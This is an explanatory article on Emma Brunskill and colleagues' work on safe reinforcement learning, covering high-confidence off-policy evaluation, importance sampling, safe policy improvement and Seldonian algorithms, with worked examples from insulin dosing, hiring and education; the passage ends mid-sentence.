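# Emma Brunskill, Seldonian algorithms and safe reinforcement learning

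## Who is Emma Brunskill, and what safety problem does she work on?

Emma Brunskill is an American computer scientist and an associate professor at Stanford University. She works on reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning where a program learns to make decisions by trying actions and receiving a score for the results. She is mainly interested in settings where trial and error is expensive or dangerous, especially health care and education. With Philip Thomas of the University of Massachusetts Amherst and several others, she developed statistical methods for checking a decision rule on old data before anyone uses it. In 2019, *Science* published the same group's framework for learning algorithms that keep the chance of a user-defined harm below a chosen limit.

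Brunskill studied at the University of Washington and at Oxford, and earned her doctorate in computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2009. She joined Carnegie Mellon University as an assistant professor in 2011 and moved to Stanford in 2017, where she now has tenure and a courtesy appointment in the Graduate School of Education. Her publications, listed in Stanford University's *Emma Brunskill*, range from proofs about how fast an algorithm can learn to chatbots that teach vocabulary and a trial of study-skills interventions across 247 online courses.

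On her homepage, *Emma Brunskill*, she gives her goal as AI systems that "learn from few samples to robustly make good decisions". In Stanford Engineering's *Emma Brunskill*, a podcast interview, she pointed out that programs learn Atari video games over millions of plays, which requires only computing, but she would much rather a tutoring program learned how to teach fractions from a few hundred people than from 100 million.

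Her homepage also places her lab in "AI Safety @Stanford", probably an informal name for the Stanford Center for AI Safety. The center is part of the engineering school, and its research ranges from proofs about neural networks to the failures of language models. The center's *Our People* lists Clark Barrett, Grace Gao and Mykel Kochenderfer as directors and Brunskill as affiliated faculty. According to the center's *Executive Overview* (2026), her work in the field is on reinforcement learning with safety constraints and sample efficiency.

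### Trial and error on people

Reinforcement learning algorithms improve by making mistakes, and some of the theory favors taking chances. Brunskill told Stanford Engineering that optimism is provably the best strategy in some problems. She gave the example of a restaurant dish that disappoints once. An optimist orders it again, since the chef may have had a bad day, and either gets a good meal or learns something. A pessimist may never find out that the dish is excellent. But a bad dinner does little harm, which may not be true of a bad dose of a drug. Before using a new decision rule on patients or pupils, one would like to know how it will perform.

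Insulin treatment, which Brunskill and Thomas later used as a test case, illustrates the terms. A person with type 1 diabetes injects insulin before a meal. Too little leaves blood sugar high, which damages the heart and blood vessels over time, while too much can make blood sugar crash, which can kill. A **policy** is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, possibly at random. Here, the policy is the rule for calculating how much insulin the patient should inject before eating.

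One run of this policy is one day, and the **return** is the total score of that run. The score might start from zero and lose points whenever blood sugar leaves the healthy range, with the heaviest losses for dangerous lows. In Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, the exact definition is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t - R_-}{R_+ - R_-}$$

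where $r_t$ is the score at step $t$ of a run with $T$ steps, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, can make later steps count for less. $R_-$ and $R_+$ are lower and upper limits on the sum, so the return always lies between 0 and 1. The same calculator produces good days and bad ones, so the quantity of interest is the expected return, meaning the average over all the days the policy could produce.

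The **behavior policy** is the policy that was in use when the data were collected, in this case the patient's existing calculator. A doctor considering a new calculator may have months of records from the existing one but none from the new one.

Brunskill had already faced this problem in education. She and Zoran Popović of the University of Washington worked on a game that teaches fractions, in which a program chose each student's next activity. She told Stanford Engineering that her team used records from around 10,000 students to find a more adaptive order of activities, and predicted that it would raise persistence, roughly how long students kept playing, by 30%. Persistence rose by that much when they tried it on another 2,000 students.

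That forecast was impressive, but a hospital can't tell from one success how far off the next forecast might be. Thomas and colleagues surveyed the methods for estimating a new policy's performance in sequential problems and found that none came with a confidence bound. Medicine adds another difficulty. In the fractions game, an algorithm chose the activities, so the researchers knew everything that had gone into each choice. But a doctor may pick a once-a-day drug because the patient works two jobs, and never write that down. Brunskill described such missing information as a big open technical challenge.

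### Who did what

The high-confidence part of this work began without Brunskill. In 2015 Thomas, then finishing his doctorate at Amherst, published *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* with Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh of Adobe Research. Their method puts a lower bound on a new policy's expected return. They applied it to online advertising, where the risk of a bad policy is financial, but the method is general. The same three followed it with *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, which presents an algorithm for choosing new policies. The user sets a minimum performance and a probability, and the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with at most that probability. Thomas included both ideas in his 2015 dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, supervised by Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning.

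Thomas then became a postdoctoral researcher with Brunskill. Their paper from Carnegie Mellon, *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, addressed how to get a usable estimate from less data, the question closest to her own research program.

The *Science* paper took three years to go from first submission, on November 11, 2016, to publication, on November 22, 2019. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, a preprint by Thomas, Bruno Castro da Silva, Barto and Brunskill, appeared in August 2017. The journal received a resubmission at the end of that month and accepted the paper in October 2019. The published version had a new title and two more authors, Stephen Giguere and Yuriy Brun, who worked mainly on classification experiments that were not in the preprint.

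The published version, *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, includes a detailed note on contributions. Thomas conceived the idea, with early guidance from Barto. Thomas and Brunskill developed the formal framework and focused on the reinforcement learning experiments, including those on diabetes. Brunskill also did part of the writing. The paper also thanks Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh for guidance on the algorithms that "initiated this line of research". Because Brunskill was the senior author and news reports often quoted her on the paper, readers can easily credit her with more than the note does.

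### Her public views on safety and fairness

Brunskill's statements about safety mostly concern trust and who gets to set the rules. When the *Science* paper appeared, she told Stanford News that the group wanted AI that "respects the values of its human users" and justifies the trust people place in it. She aimed her talk the following spring in *Guardrails for AI* (Brunskill, 2020) particularly at people who deploy AI without being experts in it. She has compared the guarantees she wants for reinforcement learning to the checks engineers run on autopilot software before a plane flies.

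Brunskill says that fairness can be handled with the same mathematics as safety. For example, a system that predicts test scores could be constrained not to overpredict for men by more than 0.05 compared with women. Such a constraint sometimes reduces accuracy for one group. She told Stanford Engineering that society, not computer scientists, should decide whether to accept that loss; the algorithm is meant to implement the decision.

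She has also been modest about the algorithms themselves. "We're not saying these are the best algorithms," she said in the Los Angeles Times article *Even computer algorithms can be biased* (2019), adding that she hoped other labs would make better ones. She and her coauthors wanted to defend the framework. Thomas had argued that doctors should be able to name the behavior they want to avoid without knowing how the algorithm works. In the same article, Leo Anthony Celi, an intensive-care doctor and MIT researcher, objected that machine learning experts have to stay involved throughout, so that they can see when an algorithm is behaving badly and fix it. He also said that doctors, nurses and pharmacists should take a larger part in development.

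Celi seems right about what happens after deployment. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not address harmful behavior that the user never considered, so somebody has to be watching to catch it. The advance check can still be useful, since a hospital can test a policy before use and keep experts on hand afterwards.

Outside her own research, Brunskill supports ethics review and regulation. In *Alumni Q&A* (Brunskill, 2022), an interview for the Rhodes Trust, she said she was in awe of AI's progress and called it essential to be aware of its potential for harm, whether deliberate or careless. She backed impact statements in research papers, Stanford's ethics and society review for internal funding, and "thoughtful regulation".

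### What a high-confidence bound is

In their 2017 preprint, Thomas and colleagues wrote that, in general, "it is impossible to guarantee that undesirable behavior will never occur". They instead offer a limit on its probability. This requires a high-confidence bound, which is a limit that is computed from data and has at most a chosen probability of being wrong.

Suppose a hospital has used a dosing policy in 100 independent cases, and three ended in harm. The hospital will accept a true harm rate of up to 10%, and it tolerates a 5% chance of error, written δ = 0.05. The observed rate of 3% may be lower than the true rate by chance, so the hospital computes an upper bound on the true rate. It uses a method that gives too low a bound for at most 5% of the data sets the hospital might have drawn. The policy passes if the bound is below 10%.

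Hoeffding's inequality is a standard tool for this. For outcomes that lie between 0 and 1 (here 1 for harm and 0 for none), the upper bound is

$$\bar{x} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the observed average and $n$ the number of cases. With δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3.00. Dividing by 200 gives 0.015, whose square root is 0.122. The bound is therefore 3% + 12.2% = 15.2%, and the policy fails.

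Student's t, the method in most introductory statistics courses, multiplies the estimated standard error of the average, here 1.71 percentage points, by 1.66 and adds the result to 3%. That gives a bound of 5.8%, so the policy passes easily. A third method, the exact binomial bound, applies because each outcome is either yes or no. It is the highest true rate at which three or fewer harms in 100 cases would occur 5% of the time. That rate is 7.6%, so the policy passes again, but by a smaller margin.

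| Upper bound on the harm rate (δ = 0.05) | 0 harms in 100 | 3 harms in 100 | 30 harms in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 12.2% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Exact binomial | 3.0% | 7.6% | 4.0% |
| Student's t | 0% | 5.8% | 3.9% |

Hoeffding's inequality is safe because it assumes only that the cases are independent and that the outcomes stay within a known range. It doesn't use the fact that harm was rare in the data, so it requires more cases. With 100 cases it cannot bring the bound under 10% even if nobody is harmed. At a steady 3% harm rate, the hospital would need 306 cases to pass. Halving the margin takes four times the data, because the margin shrinks with the square root of $n$. This is a serious drawback for Brunskill, whose stated aim is to learn from few samples.

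Student's t errs in the other direction. It assumes the average follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when the data are three ones and 97 zeros. If the true harm rate were 5.9%, about 15% of samples of 100 would contain three or fewer harms, and the t bound would be below the true rate in all of them. That is roughly three times the 5% chance of error the hospital asked for. When a sample contains no harms, the method breaks down and puts the upper bound at zero, even though a hundred good outcomes don't prove the policy harmless. With 1,000 cases, the t bound is close to the exact one.

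The exact bound works only for yes-or-no outcomes, so it can't be applied to a day's blood sugar score. Thomas and colleagues use both Hoeffding's inequality and Student's t, and they call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if its guarantee depends on assumptions that are "reasonable but false".

The hospital in this example also had results from 100 patients who had all received the policy it was checking, an advantage missing from Brunskill's problem. But three of those patients had been harmed before the check could begin.

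## How can a new policy be judged from data collected under an old one?

If the old policy sometimes makes the choices that the new one would make, its records already contain some of the new policy's results. **Off-policy evaluation** uses data collected under one policy to estimate how well another would perform. Most of the methods here start from **importance sampling**, which weights each past run by how much more or less likely it would have been under the new policy. Statisticians had used importance sampling for decades before Doina Precup, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh brought it to reinforcement learning in 2000.

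### Importance sampling

For a single past run with situations $s_1, \dots, s_T$ and actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$, the estimate of the new policy's expected return is

$$\hat{\rho} = R \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $R$ is the return of the run, $\pi_b(a \mid s)$ is the behavior policy's probability of choosing action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi_e(a \mid s)$ is the new policy's. The product is the run's weight. With many runs, one averages the weighted returns.

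The probability of a run depends on the policy's choices and on how the world responds to them, for example how a patient's blood sugar reacts to a dose. The responses follow the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio, and nobody needs to know how the patient's body works. The weight therefore equals the run's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Averaging over all the runs $\tau$ that the old policy could produce gives

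$$\sum_{\tau} \Pr(\tau \mid \pi_b)\, R(\tau)\, \frac{\Pr(\tau \mid \pi_e)}{\Pr(\tau \mid \pi_b)} = \sum_{\tau} \Pr(\tau \mid \pi_e)\, R(\tau)$$

and the right-hand side is the new policy's expected return. So the estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. The cancellation has one condition: the old policy must sometimes take every action that the new one would.

An estimate that is right on average can still be far off nearly every time. Suppose the old policy picks each of two actions half the time, and the new one picks the first action 90% of the time. Each first action multiplies a run's weight by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each second action multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Over ten steps, a run with ten first actions gets the largest possible weight, 1.8¹⁰, or about 357. The new policy would produce that run 35% of the time, but the old one produces it about once in 1,024 runs, so a data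 set of 1,000 runs has a 38% chance of not containing it. A typical run in the data, with five of each action, gets a weight of 0.006 and adds very little to the estimate.

The mean squared weight measures how much precision is lost by weighting the old data. It is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64 for one step and 1.64¹⁰, or about 141, for ten. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of old runs by this figure gives the equivalent number of runs under the new policy, so the hospital learns about as much from 1,000 old runs as it would from seven new ones.

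| Steps per run | Largest weight | Mean squared weight | Old runs worth about 100 new ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.64 | 164 |
| 10 | 357 | 141 | 14,000 |
| 20 | 127,000 | 19,800 | 2 million |
| 50 | 5.8 trillion | 55 billion | 5.5 trillion |

### A lower bound from old data

These weights also make the usual confidence bounds too loose to be useful. The margin in Hoeffding's inequality grows with the range of possible values, and weighting a return between 0 and 1 extends its range to the largest possible weight. Thomas and colleagues demonstrated the problem on mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. In 100,000 runs of 20 steps, the average weighted return was 0.191 and the largest was about 316, but the largest possible value was over a billion. Hoeffding's inequality therefore gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000,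 even though the expected return cannot be negative.

Their solution in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* was to cap every weighted return at some value $c$. Capping can only reduce the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. They then applied an inequality that uses the observed variance of the data. With a single cap for all runs, the new policy's expected return is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no less than

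$$\bar{Y} - \frac{7c \ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} - \sqrt{\frac{2V \ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\bar{Y}$ and $V$ are the average and the sample variance of the $n$ capped values. A high cap inflates the second term, while a low one throws away real returns. The method uses a twentieth of the runs to choose $c$ and the rest to compute the bound, because the proof requires a cap that doesn't depend on the data it applies to. On mountain car the best cap was around 100 and the bound came out at 0.154, which is quite close to the estimate of 0.191.

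For the advertising test, Thomas and colleagues trained a simulator on data from the website of a Fortune 50 company. In each run, a policy chose between two classes of advertisement 20 times and scored a point for each click. The old policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per run and the new one 0.086, a gain of 12%. From 2 million runs of the old policy, the method calculated a 95% lower bound of 0.077 for the new policy, just enough to show an improvement. With 5 million runs, the bound rose to 0.0803, a gain of at least 5%. The company's website had several hundred thousand visitors a day, so an advertiser could realistically collect this much data, but a diabetes patient producing one run a day would need about 5,500 years to reach 2 million runs.

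### When to replace the old policy

**Safe policy improvement** means replacing a policy only when the data show, with high confidence, that the new one is no worse. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, the user sets a minimum expected return, typically that of the old policy. The algorithm uses a fifth of the runs to choose a candidate, the policy with the best predicted return among those predicted to pass a test on the remaining runs. For the test, it uses those runs to compute a lower bound on the candidate's expected return. If the bound reaches the minimum, the algorithm outputs the candidate. Otherwise it outputs "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in place.

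The split matters because a search through many policies will find some that look good by luck. If the algorithm tested two bad policies on the same data at δ = 0.05, the chance of accepting at least one could reach 10%, and a real search covers far more than two. Setting data aside for a single test limits the chance to 5%.

With few runs, the search also tends to pick a candidate that looks excellent on the first fifth of the data and then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues reduced this problem by restricting candidates to mixtures of the old policy and a new one, and using the data to set how far a candidate may differ from the old policy. On mountain car, this cut the runs needed for an improvement under the capped bound from 900 to 400. They also tried Student's t and a bootstrap, which resamples the data to see how much the average varies. The bootstrap could support a change after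 as few as 50 runs, but its error rate is only approximately δ.

The method accepted a policy below the minimum in fewer than 0.6% of the mountain car trials, when 5% was allowed. It made no such errors in a second advertising simulator, which used data from a Fortune 20 company, but that experiment had only ten trials per method, too few to tell an error rate of zero from one of 5%.

Thomas and colleagues also applied the algorithm repeatedly, using each accepted policy to collect the next batch of data. This found better policies from the same amount of data, because the data came from increasingly good behavior. But the 5% limit on the chance of a bad replacement applies to each round separately, so the chance of at least one in ten rounds could be as high as 50%. In their experiments, they also reused old test data, which strictly speaking voids the guarantee after the first replacement,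 though they expected the effect to be small.

These methods assume that the future resembles the past. In *Predictive Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Nonstationary Decision Problems*, Thomas, Theocharous, Brunskill and colleagues (2017) called that assumption typically false, particularly in digital marketing. They instead predicted how a policy's performance will change.

### Combining a model with the weights

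Brunskill's first major paper with Thomas on this subject aimed at accuracy more than guarantees. They wanted a low mean squared error, which is the variance of an estimate plus the square of its bias. An alternative to importance sampling is to build a model by counting how often each action led from one situation to another, then use the model to compute how well the new policy would do. This estimate has low variance because it uses no importance weights, but if the model leaves something out, the estimate can stay wrong however much data one collects.

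Nan Jiang and Lihong Li had already combined the two in the doubly robust estimator, which starts from the model's prediction and uses the weights only to correct its errors:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{v}(s_0^i) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t} \gamma^t w_t^i \left[ r_t^i + \gamma \hat{v}(s_{t+1}^i) - \hat{q}(s_t^i, a_t^i) \right]$$

Here $\hat{v}(s)$ is the return the model predicts from situation $s$ onward under the new policy, $\hat{q}(s,a)$ is the same prediction if the first action is $a$, and $w_t^i$ is the weight of run $i$ up to step $t$, divided by $n$. The bracketed term is the difference between what happened at a step and what the model predicted. If the model is good, these differences are small, so the large weights multiply small numbers.

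Thomas and Brunskill made two changes. They divided each weight by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$, which adds a little bias but removes much of the variance. Then they built an estimator called MAGIC, which uses importance sampling for the first $j$ steps of a run and the model for the rest, with several values of $j$ at once. It averages the resulting estimates with the weights $\mathbf{x}$ that minimize

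$$\mathbf{x}^{\top}\left(\Omega + \mathbf{b}\mathbf{b}^{\top}\right)\mathbf{x}$$

where $\Omega$ holds the estimated variances and covariances and $\mathbf{b}$ the estimated biases. The biases are the hard part, since measuring them exactly would require the answer. MAGIC uses the distance from each estimate to a confidence interval around the importance sampling result. When data are scarce the interval is wide and most biases count as zero, which favors the model. As data accumulate, the interval narrows and exposes a bad model.

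They tested the estimators on small simulated problems, with 128 trials for each amount of data. On one four-by-four grid with a slightly wrong model, their reweighted version of the doubly robust estimator had at most a tenth of the error of any other method they compared. It also beat using the model alone by orders of magnitude on a problem where the true situation was hidden from the model. When the model was right but outcomes were random, the model alone had about a tenth of the reweighted estimator's error. MAGIC came close to the better of the two in each case, and beat both on a problem where the model was wrong only at the start of each run.

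These margins are impressive, but the test problems had few situations, and the authors designed some of them to expose each method's weakness. The best results also came from using the same data for both the model and the estimate, which the proofs don't cover. The capped bound requires estimates that are not too high on average, so it cannot simply use MAGIC's output.

### How the worse policy can win

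An accurate estimate for each policy doesn't ensure a good choice between them. In *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) call a selection method unfair, in a sense unrelated to discrimination, if it picks the worse of two policies more often than the better one. In their simplest example, one action always earns 0.1 and the other always earns 1. The old policy takes the poor action 90% of the time and the new policy always takes the good one, so their expected returns are 0.19 and 1.

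A single run from the old policy has a 90% chance of showing the poor action. The new policy would never take that action, so its estimate is 0, compared with 0.1 for the old policy. In the remaining 10% of cases, the run shows the good action, which has a weight of 10, and the estimate is 10. The estimate is correct on average, at exactly 1, but the method picks the worse policy 90% of the time.

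More data help only gradually. In a larger example from Doroudi and colleagues, a policy can take small immediate rewards or move through a chain of ten situations for much bigger ones. With 1,000 runs of 200 steps, importance sampling rated the short-sighted policy higher about 60% of the time. Dividing by the sum of the weights, which usually improves accuracy, raised that to about 95%. The method also favors policies that do well in short runs, because a long run's weight is the product of more ratios and tends to be tiny. That would be a problem in an educational game, where a student may quit early because the policy is bad.

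They proved that the choice is fair if

$$w_1 V_1 + w_2 V_2 \le |\Delta| \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\ln 2}}$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the largest possible weights for the two policies, $V_1$ and $V_2$ their largest possible returns, and $\Delta$ the true difference in expected return. Take the ten-step example above, with returns of at most 1 and a true difference of 0.1. Comparing the new policy with the old one then requires about 4.4 million runs, and that only ensures picking the better policy at least half the time. Doroudi and colleagues accept that the condition is too conservative for most uses. They also offer a practical correction for run length, which estimates each length separately and then recombines the results, but without a general guarantee.

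This problem is less serious for safe policy improvement. In the single-run example, the mistake is to keep the old policy, which misses an improvement but introduces no new harm. The problem is more serious when a hospital has already decided to drop the old policy and must choose between two new ones.

### Long runs

The standard objection to importance sampling is that the amount of data it needs can grow exponentially with the length of a run. MAGIC reduces this problem by using the model for later steps. Other researchers have replaced the product of ratios with a single ratio, which compares how often the two policies would reach a given situation and take a given action there. The 2026 paper *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* takes this approach. The single ratio doesn't compound with every extra step, but it has to be estimated, and the recorded situation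 must include everything that affects what happens next. A blood sugar reading alone would not be enough, since the effect of an insulin dose also depends on the insulin still in the body.

Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan (2026), in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL*, give a method that evaluates policies efficiently from complete runs. It requires a known behavior policy, broad coverage, and returns that are linear in known features. Surprisingly, estimating the old policy's probabilities from the data can reduce variance even when those probabilities are known, and it takes little computation. *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (2025) explains why this works in large samples and shows that it increases bias in small ones.

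Brunskill's lab has continued to work on both accuracy and confidence. OPERA, which she published with Allen Nie and others in 2024, extends blending to a weighted combination of multiple estimators. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) cites it alongside the paper that introduced MAGIC. Her *Publications* page lists PERRY, a recent preprint on using auxiliary data to construct confidence intervals for policy evaluation. A hospital now has much better estimators to choose from than in 2016, but for long runs, a tight guarantee still requires either an enormous data set or assumptions the hospital can't fully check.

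### Actions the old policy rarely took

Reweighting cannot recover the result of an action that nobody tried. If an insulin calculator always gives the same dose in the same situation, its data contain no evidence about any other dose in that situation. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) applies this to language-model agents that decide when to load a skill. Judging a new rule for that decision requires logs that include both cases where the agent loaded the skill and cases where it did not.

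The 2015 lower bound remains valid despite this problem. Returns are never negative, so leaving out the untried actions amounts to giving them the worst possible score, which makes the estimate too low on average. Estimating a rate of harm this way would count untried actions as harmless, so an evaluator concerned with harm should put a lower bound on the rate of safe outcomes instead.

Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, built similar pessimism into learning itself. Brunskill was the senior author. Batch reinforcement learning finds a new policy from a fixed data set, usually by estimating the value of each action from the best action available afterwards. If three patients happened to do well on a rare treatment, that treatment looks like the best option, and the error spreads to every decision that could lead to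 it. Liu and colleagues' update is

$$q(s,a) \leftarrow r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} \zeta(s',a')\, q(s',a')\right]$$

where $\zeta$ is 1 if the situation and action together make up at least a fraction $b$ of the data, and 0 otherwise. Poorly covered options therefore count as worth nothing. Liu and colleagues proved that, under technical assumptions, the resulting policy comes close to the best policy that mostly stays within the covered region. Earlier guarantees had required the data to cover everything any policy might do, including terrible policies that no doctor would try. The size of the possible error is another matter: for their main algorithm it grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is a factor of a million when γ = 0.99, so the theorem is a reason to trust the design more than a number to give a patient.

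The rule that the situation itself must be common proved important on a simulated hopping robot with 100,000 recorded steps. A rival method that checked only whether an action was common in its situation learned a good policy and then lost it, and adding a check on the situation prevented this. On a pole-balancing task, the new method beat both imitation of the old policy and unfiltered learning at every level of randomness in the data. But the researchers reported the best of three thresholds for that task, and a hospital could not choose a threshold by trying each one on patients. They also warned that no batch method yet had low variability and a sharp confidence interval, so a policy learned this way would still need a separate safety test.

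### Reasons missing from the records

Unrecorded causes that affect both treatment and recovery are probably the most serious objection for medicine, because more data of the same kind don't help. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are frail, but the records don't show it. Doctors give drug A to 80% of the robust patients and 20% of the frail ones, and drug B to the rest. The drugs work equally well, with 90% of robust patients and 30% of frail ones recovering on either. If every patient got drug A, 60% would recover. But the records show only that doctors chose drug A half the time and that 78% of those patients recovered, so importance sampling gives 78%. With a million patients, the confidence interval would be very narrow but still centered near 78% instead of 60%.

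The best solution is to have a program make the choices with known probabilities during data collection, as in Brunskill's fractions game. Where that isn't possible, one can assume a limit on how much the missing information affected the choices and work out the worst case. Suppose the hospital assumes that every patient had between a 20% and an 80% chance of getting drug A. Each patient who got it then stands for at least 1.25 patients. Those who took drug A and recovered were 39% of all patients, so they stand for at least 49%. Those who took it and did not recover were 11%, so they stand for at least 14%. The recovery rate under the new policy must therefore lie between 49% and 86%, which includes the true 60%. This range is wide, and the data can't confirm the assumed limits.

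Comparing several estimators helps but doesn't settle whether a new policy's estimated benefits are real. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, found that the estimated benefits of matching refugees to places in the United States were stable across a range of methods, which makes it less likely that the choice of estimator produced them. But if the records left out something that influenced both where officials placed people and how they fared, the weighting methods could all have given the same wrong answer.

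## How does a Seldonian algorithm limit the chance of harm?

The 2015 methods guard against only one kind of harm, a lower expected return. But a new insulin policy could raise the expected return and still cause dangerously low blood sugar more often. A **Seldonian algorithm** lets the user define harm, and the probability that it returns a solution that is harmful by that definition is at most δ. A solution is whatever the algorithm produces from the data, such as a policy or a formula for predicting grades.

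### How a neutral method can discriminate

Thomas and colleagues motivate the idea with an invented hiring problem. An employer wants to predict applicants' aptitude from a score of résumé quality. The applicants come from two equally common groups, A and B. Within each group, aptitude follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 1 in group A and on −1 in group B. The résumé score equals aptitude plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The employer fits a straight line by least squares, choosing the line with the smallest mean squared error.

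With enough data, that line is ŷ = 2x/3, where x is the résumé score. Aptitude has a variance of 2 across all applicants and the noise adds 1, so two thirds of the variation in scores reflects real aptitude. The line therefore shrinks every prediction toward the overall average of zero. Group A's average score is 1, so its average prediction is 2/3, which is 1/3 too low. Group B's average prediction is −2/3, which is 1/3 too high. The gap in mean error is

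$$d = \left(\tfrac{2}{3} - 1\right) - \left(-\tfrac{2}{3} + 1\right) = -\tfrac{2}{3} \approx -0.67$$

Thomas and colleagues found the same average gap over 10,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 applicants each. More data can't remove the gap, because least squares approaches a line with a gap of −0.67 as the data grow.

The bias comes from the goal of maximizing overall accuracy, because the most accurate predictions overall are too low for one group and too high for the other. The usual explanations for a biased algorithm don't apply, since the groups are the same size, the aptitude data are accurate, and the line never uses an applicant's group. The paper's claim that no curve could predict better than this line isn't quite right, because the best curve is x/2 + tanh(x/2)/2. But that curve's gap is still about −0.65, so using a straight line doesn't explain the bias.

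The employer could fit a separate line for each group, but résumés often don't state the group. Even with separate lines, the gap can return when samples are small. In another invented example, with five people per group, the average gap was 0.42.

A more common remedy is to add a penalty, so that the algorithm minimizes the squared error plus λ times the size of the gap. A line ŷ = kx with k between 0 and 1 has a gap of size 2(1 − k) and a mean squared error of 3k² − 4k + 2. Cutting the gap to 0.1 requires a slope of 0.95 and raises the error from 0.67 to 0.91. In Thomas and colleagues' simulations, the smallest λ that achieved this was about 4.9. Their formula as printed gives 0.85, so the code probably scaled the penalty differently. Either way, the employer could not know the right λ without much more data or analysis. Choosing a limit on the gap itself is far easier, because that limit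 is in the same units as aptitude.

### The Seldonian optimization problem

Machine learning usually starts from the question of which solution is best. Thomas and colleagues instead ask the designer to find the best algorithm:

$$\arg\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} f(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big(g_i(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

Here $D$ is the data set, $a(D)$ is the solution that algorithm $a$ returns from it, and $f$ measures how useful the algorithm is. Each $g_i$ and its $\delta_i$ form a **behavioral constraint**. The function $g_i$ measures undesirable behavior, and values above zero are unacceptable. The highest permitted probability of returning an unacceptable solution is $\delta_i$. The employer might choose $g(\theta) = |d(\theta)| - 0.1$, where $\theta$ is a line and $d(\theta)$ is its gap. Finding the best algorithm is generally intractable,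 so an algorithm counts as Seldonian if it meets the constraints and is designed to score well on $f$, even if it isn't optimal.

The probability is over data sets, not over uses of the line. A given line either has a gap above 0.1 or it doesn't, and chance comes in through which applicants happened to be in the data. If 1,000 employers each drew their own data from the same population and ran the algorithm with δ = 0.05, on average no more than 50 of them would get a line that breaks the limit. Those employers would have a biased line every time they used it.

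A user who cares about the rate of harm has to define $g$ in terms of that rate. For a program that classifies tumors, $g$ could be defined to be above zero whenever the program calls more than 0.1% of malignant tumors benign. Then δ limits the chance that the training data produce a program with a miss rate above 0.1%.

Under the guarantee, a run that returns nothing also counts as safe. Suppose the data are so scarce that 940 of the 1,000 employers get no line. The guarantee would still hold if 50 of the other 60 lines were biased. An employer who receives a line therefore can't conclude that the line has a 95% chance of being fair. Each constraint also has its own limit on the chance of failure, so with two constraints at 5% each, the chance of breaking at least one could reach 10%.

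Seldonian algorithms are named after Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Thomas and colleagues explain in their supplement that Asimov's three laws of robotics failed in Seldon's universe because they required certainty, and that the problem Seldon solved would probably have needed probabilistic constraints.

### Why testing every solution fails

The obvious approach, computing a high-confidence bound for every possible solution and returning the most accurate one that passes, can fail with probability greater than δ because each unsafe candidate has its own chance of passing by luck. Suppose there are 27 unsafe candidates, each with an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁷, or 75%. If the unsafe candidates are also the most accurate, as in the résumé example, the algorithm will return one of them whenever any passes.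 In general, the failure probability can be as high as δ times the number of possible solutions, up to 100%, and there are infinitely many possible lines.

With a short list of candidates, the designer can divide the allowed chance of a false pass among them. Testing each of the 27 at 0.18% keeps the total chance below 5%. Thomas and colleagues' insulin algorithm does this with a small set of candidates fixed in advance. When there are too many candidates for this, the algorithm can choose one before the test.

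### Candidate selection and the safety test

Their regression algorithm uses the second approach and splits the data the same way as the 2015 method for policies. It uses 20% of the data to pick a **candidate solution**, the one line it might return. The **safety test** then uses the other 80% to compute a high-confidence upper bound on $g$ for that line. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the line. Otherwise it returns **No Solution Found**.

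Suppose the employer has records of 10,000 applicants, half from each group, so 8,000 go to the safety test. The algorithm pairs each applicant from group A with one from group B and subtracts one prediction error from the other. The average of these 4,000 differences estimates the gap. For a line with a slope close to 1, the differences have a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the standard error of the average is about 0.022. The gap could be too large in either direction, so each direction gets half of δ, and Student's t gives a margin of about 0.043. The candidate passes if its measured gap is below about 0.057, a test the least-squares line will almost certainly fail.

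If the algorithm simply chose the most accurate line, it would therefore return No Solution Found nearly every time. It has to choose the most accurate line that it predicts will pass. For a single constraint, the prediction requires

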